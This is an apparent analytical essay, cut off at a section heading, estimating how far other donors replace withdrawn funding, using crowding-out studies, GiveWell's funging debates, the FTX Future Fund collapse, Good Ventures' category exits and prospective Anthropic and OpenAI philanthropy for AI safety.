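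Whether studies find that government support reduces donations (crowding out) or increases them (crowding in) depends mostly on their method. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in the meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations*, found crowding out in about two thirds of estimates and crowding in for the rest. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents in experiments but raised them by 6 cents in nonexperimental data. A second meta-analysis, *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, covers 60 studies and 637 estimates and finds almost no correlation between government grants and donations. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018), in *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?*, compared countries and rejected the crowding-out hypothesis.

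The gap between experiments and field data has two possible explanations. One is that participants in an experiment usually see what others contribute, while real donors often don't. If that is the reason, the field figure is right for ordinary donors, and the experimental one may be closer for donors who follow each other's grants. The other is that popular causes attract both government and private money, which hides crowding out in field data. A well-liked library, for example, would attract both even if neither affected the other. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *When Government Pulls Back, Donors Don't Always Step Up, Study Says* describes a survey of American libraries that found at least a dollar of donations for each dollar of federal support, but the researcher cautioned that he couldn't prove that cuts change what donors do.

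Andreoni and Payne's estimate changed from slight crowding in to heavy crowding out once they corrected for this problem, so the near-zero average probably understates how much donors and charities make up for lost funding. But the laboratory figure of 64 cents is not a good substitute for the field studies, because people in a laboratory are dividing small sums that an experimenter has just given them.

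### Gifts from large private donors

Economists do not seem to have measured a large private donor's exit as Dokko measured the NEA's. The closest good study, Walsh's *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (2025), examined a large donor's arrival, using the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott's gifts to 567 American nonprofits between 2020 and 2022. The gifts were unexpected and unrestricted, and averaged $8.4 million, nearly as much as a typical recipient's revenue in 2019. Walsh matched each recipient to four similar nonprofits that received nothing from Scott and compared how their finances changed. Within two years, the recipients had attracted further contributions worth 64 per cent of the average gift.

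So other donors gave more after Scott arrived. A survey of more than 700 of her grantees, reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacKenzie Scott's Donations Boosted Beneficiaries and Avoided the Pitfalls Some Feared* (2022), also found that fears of other donors pulling back were largely unfounded. If an exit reversed this, a group that lost $1 million from one donor would lose another $640,000 from others, and *s* would be −0.64. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Scott's gifts brought publicity, and recipients could use some of the money to grow, which gave other donors something new to fund. A donor who leaves quietly for reasons unrelated to the grantee doesn't undo either effect, though one who leaves because the work disappointed them might.

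Large donors supply more than money. In a $100 million funding competition, the sponsoring foundation offered publicity, introductions and advice to some applicants who didn't win. According to *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?*, a January 2026 working paper, this support brought those applicants more than $40 million in the following years. If such a donor leaves, another donor who only matches its grants does not replace this support.

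These figures all cover the charity that received the money, and the field as a whole may gain or lose a different amount. Mayo (2021), in *How do big gifts affect rival charities and their donors?*, found that big gifts increased donations to charities close to the recipient but reduced donations to charities that donors saw as substitutes. Two groups working on the same alignment problem could plausibly fit either description.

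### How far this carries over to AI safety

The American evidence comes mostly from charities that can write to thousands of potential donors. An AI safety group typically depends on a few institutions that already know about it. More fundraising might still help, but nothing suggests that it would bring in $5.64 per dollar spent. Since fundraising accounts for most or all of the offset that Andreoni and Payne measured, there is strong reason to expect a smaller offset in AI safety.

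On the other hand, AI safety funders talk to each other and read each other's grant announcements, so they are much more likely to notice a funding gap. They also tend to say they care about results rather than credit, and donors who do should behave more as the public-goods model predicts.

The size of the loss also matters. When the US government cut its funding of nonprofits in 2025, private donors could not have made up the difference, because total government funding is around three times total foundation funding, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A third of U.S. nonprofits that serve communities lost government funding*. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofits Say Foundation Funding Didn't Meet Expectations in 2025, New Data Shows* quotes a foundation leader whose board had agreed not to replace lost federal money. MinistryWatch reported that a $1 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation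 kept programmes running at Illinois Humanities, a cultural group that had lost federal grants, but didn't close the gap. These are anecdotes, but they fit the example of the $900 donor.

Donors also avoid some subjects more than others. On Think Tanks' *When donors leave* reports that in India, education and health still attract substantial money, while groups working on governance and rights struggle because domestic donors hesitate to support them. Within AI safety, political campaigning could struggle in a similar way if it appeals to fewer donors than technical research does.

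For a single grantee, an offset share of about 0.6 is defensible if the loss is modest and the group has other donors to approach, while a share of zero or below is defensible if a dominant, respected funder leaves. The share for the field as a whole is generally lower, because some of the replacement money would have gone to other AI safety groups.

### Funging, matching and splitting

The donors described so far reacted to each other without a plan, but a large donor can decide in advance how to respond to others. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) sets out three ways to do this. GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, was then advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through a joint project called Open Philanthropy that later became Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures could have paid for most of what GiveWell's top charities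 needed, so GiveWell had to recommend how much of that Good Ventures should leave to the public.

Under funging, Good Ventures would wait until individuals had given in December and then fill whatever gap remained. A $100 gift from an individual would reduce the foundation's grant by $100. The charities would be fully funded, but individuals who noticed would have no reason to give to them. Under matching, Good Ventures would add a dollar for each dollar from individuals. That would encourage them to give, but it would also let them decide where the foundation's money went. Under splitting, Good Ventures would commit to paying a fair share of the gap, whatever others did.

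GiveWell chose splitting for that year. It recommended that Good Ventures fund either all the "must-fund" gaps ($24.9 million) or half of the wider set of gaps that suited individual donors, whichever was larger, which came to about $44.4 million. Good Ventures dropped this approach in 2016 and began to set its grants to these charities from an overall budget.

The three policies have very different results when a small donor leaves. If someone who gave a charity $100 a year stops, a large donor who funges gives it $100 more, so the offset share is 1. With splitting, the offset share is 0. With matching, the charity also loses $100 from the large donor, so the offset share is −1. A cap on the large donor's share can have the same effect as matching. Open Philanthropy said it typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding. If a group is already at that limit and another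 donor withdraws $100,000, the large donor has to withdraw $100,000 too or exceed the limit.

A drawback of splitting is that a large donor leaves an opportunity it considers excellent partly unfunded, even though it could fund all of it, so that others have a reason to give. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman found this troubling and asked what a funder must believe to justify it. One possible answer is that the funder expects to find even better uses for the money later.

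### How splitting becomes funging over time

GiveWell thought that splitting would avoid "any reality or appearance" of funging. In 2016 Carl Shulman, a researcher who consulted for GiveWell, showed that this holds only if each year's funding gap disappears at the end of the year. If a charity can still use the money next year, a small donor's gift this year shrinks the gap that the large donor will split next year, so the large donor gives less.

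Suppose a charity needs $100,000, and each year a large donor pays half of whatever is still missing. The large donor gives $50,000 in year one. If no small donors give, the charity still needs $50,000 in year two, so the large donor gives $25,000. After two years the charity has $75,000.

Now suppose a small donor gives $10,000 at the end of year one. The charity then needs only $40,000 in year two, and the large donor gives half of that, $20,000. After two years the charity has $80,000, which is only $5,000 more than it would have had without the small donor's gift. If the large donor fills half the remaining gap again in year three, the difference falls to $2,500, and after year four it falls to $1,250.

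The large donor has kept its promise every year and has still offset most of the gift by giving less itself. How quickly this happens depends on how often the large donor recalculates. If it filled half the remaining gap every day for a month, only about 50 cents of a billion-dollar gap would be left, and an early gift from anyone else would add almost nothing to the total.

In practice, some opportunities expire. A researcher who can't get a grant takes another job, and next year there is nothing to fund. A small donor's gift then has a lasting effect if it pays for something that would have disappeared before the large donor got to it. Suppose a fraction *x* of the unfilled gap expires each year before the large donor pays half of the rest. The share of a gift that isn't funged in the end is:

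*x* + *x*(1 − *x*)/2 + *x*(1 − *x*)²/4 + … = 2*x*/(1 + *x*)

If 10 per cent of the gap expires each year, $100 from a small donor adds about $18 in the long run. It adds $40 if 25 per cent expires, and $67 if half does. Early gifts can also increase what the large donor gives, by helping a young charity grow so that it needs more money the next year. For a new research group, this increase could be larger than the reduction in the large donor's giving.

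The same arithmetic applies when a small donor leaves. The group is short by the whole gift at first. A large donor who splits the remaining gap each year then gradually makes up the part of the shortfall that can still be filled. If a research group has to let someone go in the meantime, the later money may not restore the work. Shulman suggested that a large donor could avoid offsetting small donors' decisions in this way by splitting only the gaps that are new each year.

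### Whether small donors add anything

If a large donor fills every good funding gap it finds, small donors seem to have two poor options. They can give to a group the large donor supports, and displace its money, or give to a group it has considered and turned down, which may not be worth funding. Critics on the EA Forum have made this argument, and one concluded that donating to a popular charity could amount to donating to Dustin Moskovitz.

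Todd replied that the displaced money is still available to spend. If someone gives $1,000 to a research group that Open Philanthropy supports, either the group has $1,000 more, or Open Philanthropy has $1,000 more for something else of similar value. In his illustration, longtermist donors have $10 billion. The first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar, and the next $10 billion does 100. An extra $1 million from small donors would therefore do 100 units per dollar, which is below the large donors' average of 190 but the same as the last dollar they spend.

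A formula shows what they disagree about. Suppose a small donor stops giving, the large donor makes up a fraction *f* of the gift, and each dollar it uses for this would otherwise have done *v* times as much good elsewhere in the field. Then the field's offset share is:

*s* = *f*(1 − *v*)

With *f* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8, *s* is 0.18. The group loses only a tenth of the gift, but the field loses 82 per cent of its value because the large donor has less to spend on everything else. If the large donor would never have used the money, *v* is 0 and *s* is 0.9, so the small donor's gift made little difference. The critics think *v* is low, while Todd thinks it is close to 1.

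Their best evidence for a low *v* was that Open Philanthropy had been giving away less than 2 per cent of its assets a year. If it lacked good grants rather than money, an extra $1,000 would go unspent. One critic added that the problem should be worse in research than in global health, because research groups spend mostly on salaries, and once a group has hired everyone worth hiring, the next candidate may be much weaker. Todd answered that returns decline gradually, because a group can nearly always find a way to spend 1 per cent more, and that Open Philanthropy was holding money back because it expected to find better grants as it grew.

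Todd is probably right that the money will have some value eventually, since the donors intend to give nearly all of it away. But the critics have a point about the present, because if the shortage of grantmakers is as severe as Coefficient Giving's recruiters say, a dollar that a small donor frees up may go unspent for years.

Being funged can be an advantage for a small donor who trusts the large one. Sanjay, who works at the donor advice organisation SoGive, argued that inexperienced donors can deliberately fund groups that Open Philanthropy supports. This would leave Open Philanthropy, which has more expertise, to find a better grant while the donors learn about the field. He warned that this works only if funging happens, because otherwise the group may end up with more money than it needs.

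Funging is worse for donors who disagree with the large funder. One donor to animal charities thought the average grant from a large animal welfare fund did a third to half as much good as a grant to his favourite group. If the fund fully funged his gift to that group, his gift would do half to two thirds less good by his own estimate.

Small donors can avoid funging by giving where the large funder won't. A foundation may find a $500 grant too small to be worth assessing, or a project too odd or embarrassing to support. A small donor may also know a researcher whose ability isn't obvious on paper, or may pay before a foundation finishes its assessment. When such a donor leaves, *f* is close to 0 because nobody else was about to make those grants. So a donor who gives $20,000 a year to unknown researchers may be harder to replace, per dollar, than someone who gives $200,000 to a well-known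 institute.

### Money that may arrive too late

Even if the large donor eventually spends the freed money, it may not do so in time. A toy model on the EA Forum applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The model assumes that a large donor will make sure a charity is fully funded this year whatever a small donor does, so a small donor's gift leaves the large donor with more to spend later. It also assumes that money has no charitable use once AGI arrives.

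If the large donor spends a constant fraction *r* of its starting capital each year and AGI arrives after *t* years, it will have spent a fraction *rt* of that capital by then, or all of it if *rt* is at least 1. On average, the same fraction of the freed money will have done some good. With *r* at 5 per cent and AGI in ten years, a small donor's dollar is worth 50 cents.

Since nobody knows *r* or *t*, the model averages over a range of values for each. It uses a guess at Open Philanthropy's spending on global health and forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, of a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2039. On these numbers, a small donor should value a gift to a charity the large donor would have funded at 55 per cent of face value. If the chance of AGI is instead 25 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2030, the figure is about 35 per cent. In either case, a small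 donor would do better to support a charity just below the large donor's standard, as long as it is more than that percentage as good.

In the formula above, *f* is 1 and *v* is 0.55 or 0.35, so the offset share when a small donor leaves is 0.45 or 0.65. The departure matters less as the time until AGI gets shorter, because the large donor fills the gap with money it might otherwise never have used.

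Each assumption makes small donors look less useful. Funging is rarely complete. The large donor might spend faster as AGI approached, and if AGI took years to transform the economy, it would still have time to use the money. Allowing for that raises the 55 per cent by about five percentage points. The model's creator was confident that the effect is real but thought it was probably smaller than calculated. The figures are also for global health, where the large donor was spending slowly by choice. In AI safety, a funder who expects AGI soon has a strong reason to spend before it arrives, so *r* should be higher and the discount smaller, unless the funder can't find enough grantmakers to spend the money well.

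## What happened when funders of AI safety withdrew

In theory, the offset share for a departing donor could be anything from below zero to one. Two large withdrawals since 2022 give some idea of what it has been in AI safety. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which ended its charitable fund. In 2023 and 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work. FTX's bankruptcy is the better natural experiment because it had nothing to do with how well the grantees were doing. Good Ventures chose what to drop, and other donors may have had doubts about the same groups.

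### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the businesses of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, launched in February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) puts the fund's AI safety grants from February to August 2022 at about $32 million. Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

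The FTX Future Fund distributed much of its AI money through regranting. It gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. These regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants. The fund thought most of the regrants went to projects it wouldn't otherwise have known about, but it expected that other donors would have funded most of the best grants its own staff picked. Its staff would therefore have predicted a high offset share for the grants they chose and a low one for the regrants.

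After FTX went bankrupt, some researchers never received the money they had been promised, and others tried to repay their grants before they were ordered to (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). FTX's new managers asked recipients of contributions to return them by the end of February 2023, and one university prepared to send back nearly $500,000, according to Brownell (2023). A grantee who returns money loses past funding as well as future funding, so the withdrawal was larger than the grants FTX would have made next.

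### How Open Philanthropy responded

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the obvious replacement for the Future Fund. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism, which it called its longtermist areas. It expected many more applicants and needed to work out how much stricter to be. Meanwhile it invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had not received their money, or who wanted to set aside what they had received for FTX's creditors. One resulting grant gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for research on how neural networks generalise. Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, said large private donors could contribute to this rescue effort, "effectively funging us" (replacing some of its own spending), or take on some of the applications themselves.

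To set its new standard, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-associated funders, by asking which of any two it would rather make. It sorted the list into tiers and decided to fund everything in the top four and some of the fifth. About 40 per cent of its own past spending fell in the top four tiers and about 70 per cent in the top five, so its best guess was that 55 per cent would still qualify. A reader counted 142 longtermist grants in that period, worth about $235 million, which implies that roughly $106 million of past grants would have fallen short of the new standard.

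Yet Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, so the stricter standard mostly changed who got the money. A strong Future Fund grantee could recover everything it had lost, while a weaker group that Open Philanthropy would have supported in 2021 was no longer funded. The effect on the field can be estimated with the formula for a large donor who fills a gap, *s* = *f*(1 − *v*). If Open Philanthropy replaced 60 per cent of the lost grants with money that would otherwise have done half as much good, then *s* = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Both inputs are illustrative, since Open Philanthropy has published neither.

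The funder might have been able to replace more of the lost money, since it could have roughly doubled its spending before it was on course to run out within about 20 years. Some commenters on its announcement urged it to spend more for a year or so. They argued that the Future Fund had already vetted these projects, and that a sudden shortage of money leaves unusually good ones unfunded. They also argued that if new billionaires were likely to arrive later, it made little sense to be strict now and lenient then. Others replied that a grant from the Future Fund didn't prove a project was good, and suggested about three months of funding to help weaker projects wind down.

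FTX's collapse was only one reason for the stricter standard. Meta's share price had also fallen, which reduced the money available from Open Philanthropy's main donors, and the number of people seeking grants was growing. Some of the 45 per cent of past grants that no longer qualified would probably have failed a new standard even if FTX had survived.

### A rough offset share for FTX

The Future Fund's $32 million in about half a year is equivalent to $64 million a year. The clearest increase from another funder came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. SFF gave about $18 million to all its causes in 2022 and, by McAleese's figures, about $30 million to AI safety alone in 2023, so its AI safety funding rose by at least $12 million. The 2023 figure includes Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that Tallinn largely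 funded. Two other new sources, Manifund's regranting programme and the Foresight Institute's AI Safety Fund, together committed about $3 million.

| What the $15 million increase is compared with | Offset share |
|---|---|
| A year of Future Fund grants at its 2022 pace ($64M) | 0.23 |
| Only the AI safety grants it made by August 2022 ($32M) | 0.47 |
| Either, if the others would have given more anyway | 0 |

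These figures leave out Open Philanthropy, because the money it gave to former Future Fund grantees seems to have come mostly from other grants in the same areas. If it spent more on AI safety than it otherwise would have, the offset share is higher. But a July 2023 projection had the main funders giving about 30 per cent less to AI safety that year than in 2022, although others who surveyed the field thought it underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving.

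The main confounder is the growth of the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and interest in AI risk rose quickly afterwards, so Tallinn might well have given more in 2023 even if the Future Fund had survived. An offset share of about 0.2 over the first year therefore seems reasonable to me, and 0.5 looks like the upper end. The long-run figure could be higher or lower, depending on how large the Future Fund would have become. If it had granted its planned $100 million to $1 billion a year, with the same 15 per cent going to AI, its AI grants would have totalled $15 million to $150 million a year.

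Other donors replaced even less of the Future Fund's capacity to find projects. It had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors across all causes, while Manifund's programme began with about $2 million. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was short of people to assess grants and had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals, had people to assess them but was then short of about $450,000 a month, partly because Open Philanthropy had switched from funding it directly to matching other donors' gifts.

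### People who had changed careers

The Future Fund had paid for more than 30 people to retrain or move into new work, with grants ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. One of its regrantors persuaded a law graduate to work on biosecurity policy instead of joining a law firm, and the fund approved the graduate's grant within 24 hours because the firm was waiting for an answer. Speed was one of the programme's main attractions, but it also meant that people made major decisions relying on a funder less than a year old.

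When the money stopped, established organisations could often carry on. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had been counting on further payments from another Bankman-Fried charity. Its leaders told staff they would use other resources to continue the work, according to Fortune (2022). Individuals had less to fall back on. Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a PhD programme at Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*.

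Open Philanthropy later gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions, enough to pay about ten people $75,000 each. Other grantees got help through organisations that Open Philanthropy funded separately. Nobody has published a count of how many people left the field. One observer guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions that were costly, hard to reverse and regrettable once the money was gone.

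These losses don't show up in a comparison of annual grant totals. Even if another donor had restored every dollar by 2024, a student who left a PhD in 2023 might not have come back. The people who stayed were competing for roughly the old level of funding with everyone the Future Fund had drawn in. A donor who promises money and then withdraws can therefore leave some people worse off than if the donor had never appeared.

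### When one funder's grant reduced another's

A dispute on the EA Forum about Open Philanthropy and SFF shows one case of funging. An AI safety project applied to Open Philanthropy and was in discussions with it around the end of 2022. In the meantime, SFF gave the project $200,000. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of two proposed budgets, minus that $200,000.

The critic who first raised the case accused Open Philanthropy of breaking a promise, but withdrew the accusation after learning the order of events. The applicant still found the outcome troubling, because SFF's gift had freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend on its own priorities and had done nothing for SFF's. The applicant also regretted not making clear that the SFF money wasn't tied to the programme Open Philanthropy was funding.

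If SFF had not given the $200,000, Open Philanthropy would presumably have paid it, so the project's own offset share would have been 1. The field would still have lost whatever Open Philanthropy did with the money it saved. An Open Philanthropy staff member, who didn't know which project this was, agreed that a funder shouldn't fully offset another's grant after agreeing to fund a project. But a researcher who had a similar experience found such offsetting "extremely reasonable". After an FTX grant fell through, another funder had covered part of the researcher's salary, and Open Philanthropy paid the rest. The researcher needed money for a fixed period of work and had no use for more.

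A funder may also have good reason to reduce a grant even when the recipient would like more. A new group with twice the money may expand too fast, so a funder who thinks $100,000 is the right amount could reasonably withdraw if someone else provides it. But if grantees expect this, they have a reason to hide their other funding, and smaller funders have a reason to avoid any project that the largest funder might support.

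Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and has recommended grants for SFF, described a compromise in which two funders each pay half of what they think a project should get. If one wants it to have $200,000 and the other $500,000, the project gets $350,000. This gives both funders some influence. But taken literally, it means the project would have got the full $500,000 from the more enthusiastic funder if the other had never been interested.

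### Good Ventures drops whole categories

Good Ventures, which pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, remained the largest source of AI safety money but stopped funding some kinds of work. By January 2025 it had dropped many Republican-leaning think tanks and work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally (digital sentience). It had also stopped funding groups associated with the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk. These included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, and Lightcone, which runs the movement's main forum, LessWrong.

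Benjamin Todd, who had just helped SFF choose its grants, guessed that groups in these and other categories outside Good Ventures' scope had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups to get funding in SFF's latest round. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million, but gave more than $19 million because there were so many good applicants. This still left funding gaps, and SFF published a list of what it would have funded with another $5 million or $10 million. Lightcone in particular was far short of what it needed.

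These grants allow a crude estimate of how much of the withdrawn funding others replaced. SFF spent about $9 million more than the middle of its planned range. If all of that was replacement and the unfilled gap was $10 million, others replaced 9/(9 + 10), or 47 per cent. Using the top of the planned range instead gives 29 per cent, and using the bottom gives 58 per cent. The real share could easily be lower, because some of the extra spending went to groups that Good Ventures had never dropped, and SFF's list included only the gaps it would have filled next.

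Todd's estimate about standards provides a rough check. Suppose every doubling of a group's budget does the same extra good, so an extra dollar does three times as much good when the budget is a third as large. A standard 1.5 to 3 times as high then suggests these groups had one third to two thirds of the money they would have had on equal terms. If Good Ventures used to provide 80 per cent of a typical group's budget, as it often did for groups it still supported, other donors' share of the original budget would have grown from 20 per cent to between 33 and 67 per cent. That increase would have replaced 17 to 58 per cent of what Good Ventures withdrew. Both estimates depend on Todd's impressions or on SFF's plans, but they are well below full replacement in the first year or so.

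Outcomes varied by category. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, now has a fund for digital minds. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit whose interests include AI welfare, planned to give about $100 million to AI safety and related work in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2025. Neither has published how much goes to digital sentience, and both might have supported it even if Good Ventures had stayed. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a grant programme expected to give about $20 million that year, with initial money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures and others. Moskovitz is therefore again funding a programme with rationalist roots, after a gap of perhaps two years, although his money there is for grants and does not cover Lightcone's own running costs.

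The evidence on right-leaning policy groups is disputed. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team said that the team had consistently found other donors for such work, that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, and that the shortage was of promising projects. Habryka doubted this. As he understood it, outside donors turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy passed to them, and he thought people were less likely to start a group if they knew the largest funder would not fund them.

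Both could be right. If a donor's exit discourages founders, the remaining donors see few applications and may have enough money for all of them. An offset share calculated from those applications will be too high, because it leaves out the groups that were never founded.

As with FTX, growth in donor interest makes it hard to tell whether other donors gave because a funder had left. More donors became interested in AI between 2023 and 2026, so a group that Good Ventures dropped could have recovered its old budget from donors who would have supported it anyway.

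### Who funds the field now

The figures below are partly public totals and partly guesses from announcements and job advertisements.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Plan or estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
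| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20M |

These amounts can't simply be added up, because funders give money to one another and define AI safety differently. Longview's figure for 2026 assumes the second half of the year will match the first. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 comes from the public grants of two of its funds, while its own figure of $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Estimates for the whole field differ even more. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies between $450 million and $750 million for 2024, whereas a scenario model discussed below starts from $220 million for 2025.

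With those caveats, Coefficient Giving provided about three quarters of the listed total in 2025 and expects to provide a little over half in 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on it. But if it had withdrawn at the start of 2026, the other funders would have had to give about 2.3 times what they planned to replace its money. Other funders did not increase their giving by nearly that much after FTX collapsed or after Good Ventures partially withdrew.

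Coefficient Giving thinks large gaps remain. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. One reason is that some of the best opportunities fall outside what Good Ventures will fund. Another is that many groups limit any single funder to a minority of their funding, so an outside gift also lets Good Ventures give more. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, so it had a reason to estimate high. Still, if other donors had already filled the gaps Good Ventures left, an extra dollar from a new donor shouldn't do so much more good than one from Good Ventures.

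### The shortage of people to assess grants

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while its technical team tripled. Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that the range of impact per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that good projects had gone unfunded for lack of people to assess them. If the team had already funded nearly everything good at $40 million, the next $100 million should have done noticeably less per dollar. However, the grantmakers were judging their own choices, and the supply of projects was also growing.

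Even after that growth, only three grant investigators on the technical team were handling the $140 million in late 2025. Hazell guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously assessed AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving had about 70 full-time staff on AI safety and Longview had 13, according to a later count, but many of them presumably do work other than assessing grants. Tyler John, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, recalled regularly seeing proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to review them properly.

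A funder with money it hasn't been able to spend gives up little by replacing a departed donor, so *v* in *s* = *f*(1 − *v*) is close to 0. But *f*, the fraction of the lost funding it replaces, is likely to be small, because the shortage of assessors that left its money unspent also makes it hard to take on the donor's grantees. Groups it has funded before are the exception, since renewing a known grant takes less work than assessing a new one.

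A departing grantmaker may therefore be harder to replace than the money they move. If three people are responsible for $140 million in grants and one resigns, someone else has to handle about $47 million of them. Some of those grants may come late or not at all, even though the donor hasn't withdrawn any money.

### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic

Much larger sums may be coming. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, held a stake worth roughly $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. It plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the $250 million in the table is a guess at the share for AI safety and related work. Its "AI resilience" programme has only about two staff and covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

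Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, a reprint of an Associated Press report. At that valuation, the company's pledge is worth about $75 billion. The founders' pledges are worth about $150 billion if each founder still holds the stake of just over 1.8 per cent that Forbes reported earlier. Other employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts.

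If 1 per cent of the founders' pledges went to AI safety each year, that would be $1.5 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's plan for 2026. But AI safety organisations can't yet count on this money to replace a donor who leaves. The pledges aren't legally binding, the founders can give to any cause, and someone would still have to find grantees. Insiders usually have to wait several months after a flotation before they can sell their shares. They may then put the proceeds into a donor-advised fund, which gives them an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the money on.

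These delays reduce how much of the lost funding is replaced. Suppose a research group loses $1 million a year, and a new shareholder is 80 per cent likely to give it the same amount. If selling the shares takes a year and assessing the group takes another six months, the new money can cover only the last six months of a two-year period. The expected replacement is 0.8 × $500,000 = $400,000 out of $2 million, an offset share of 0.2. The group may also have laid off its researchers before the new money arrives.

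*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), which models funding as of July 2026, before the flotation, estimates how much of their wealth Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can sell, give away each year and direct to AI safety. In the base case, annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field can use only $920 million well. About $20 billion accumulates unspent between 2028 and 2032, and the field can't absorb the full annual amount until 2033.

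Chuzeville stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. The scenario probably starts too low, at least on a broad definition of AI safety. Its $920 million for 2028 is less than Coefficient Giving alone expected to give in 2026. If funders carry out their 2026 plans without a large drop in quality, the field can absorb money faster than in the model. The model's $78 billion for the founders' wealth is also well below what their reported stakes were worth at flotation. The basic mechanism still seems right, because a fortune can become available in a day, while training a grantmaker or building a research group takes years.

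Major AI safety donors can also lose money at the same time. In 2022, FTX's Future Fund disappeared soon after a fall in technology shares had shrunk the wealth behind Open Philanthropy. Anthropic is a listed company and not a fraud like FTX, but its share price can fall, and OpenAI's value would probably fall with it. If a crash in AI shares forced one major donor to withdraw, the others would have less money to replace its funding. An offset share measured when a single donor leaves in good times would overstate how much they would replace in a crash.

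### Lobbying and politically sensitive work

Some funding gaps could stay open even if the field had more money than it could use. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for political campaigns and faces tight limits on supporting lobbying. Other funders avoid political work by choice. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, for example, looks for projects that will appeal to a wide range of donors, which tends to rule out controversial ones.

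The source of the money also matters. Coefficient Giving points out that conservative groups benefit from conservative funders, and groups working on European policy from European ones. Todd counted more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem influenced by an American organisation. Suppose one of them loses $1 million from a European donor and an American foundation replaces every dollar. If officials then trust the think tank less and its work does only 60 per cent as much good as before, the group's offset share is 0.6.

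This leaves political work dependent on a few individuals. Tallinn's priorities include legal liability for AI developers, speed limits on AI and ways to switch systems off. In the round Todd worked on, SFF gave $1.6 million to the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had supported the center in 2023 but, according to Todd, was no longer funding it. SFF plans to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, about the same as before, while other funders grow. If Tallinn stopped giving, Coefficient Giving would have more than enough money to replace him, but much of that money comes from a foundation that can't legally fund some of the work he supports.

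Anthropic's shareholders could fund campaigns to restrict the AI industry, provided they give as individuals and haven't already moved their shares into a foundation or a donor-advised fund. But that industry made them rich, and critics on the EA Forum expect them to prefer technical research. These critics fear that groups calling for a halt to AI development will get little. Some shareholders may fund such campaigns anyway, but until they do, a donor who gives $100,000 to one is probably much harder to replace than a donor who gives the same amount to a well-known technical group.

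## How research vacancies are filled, and how hiring differs from giving

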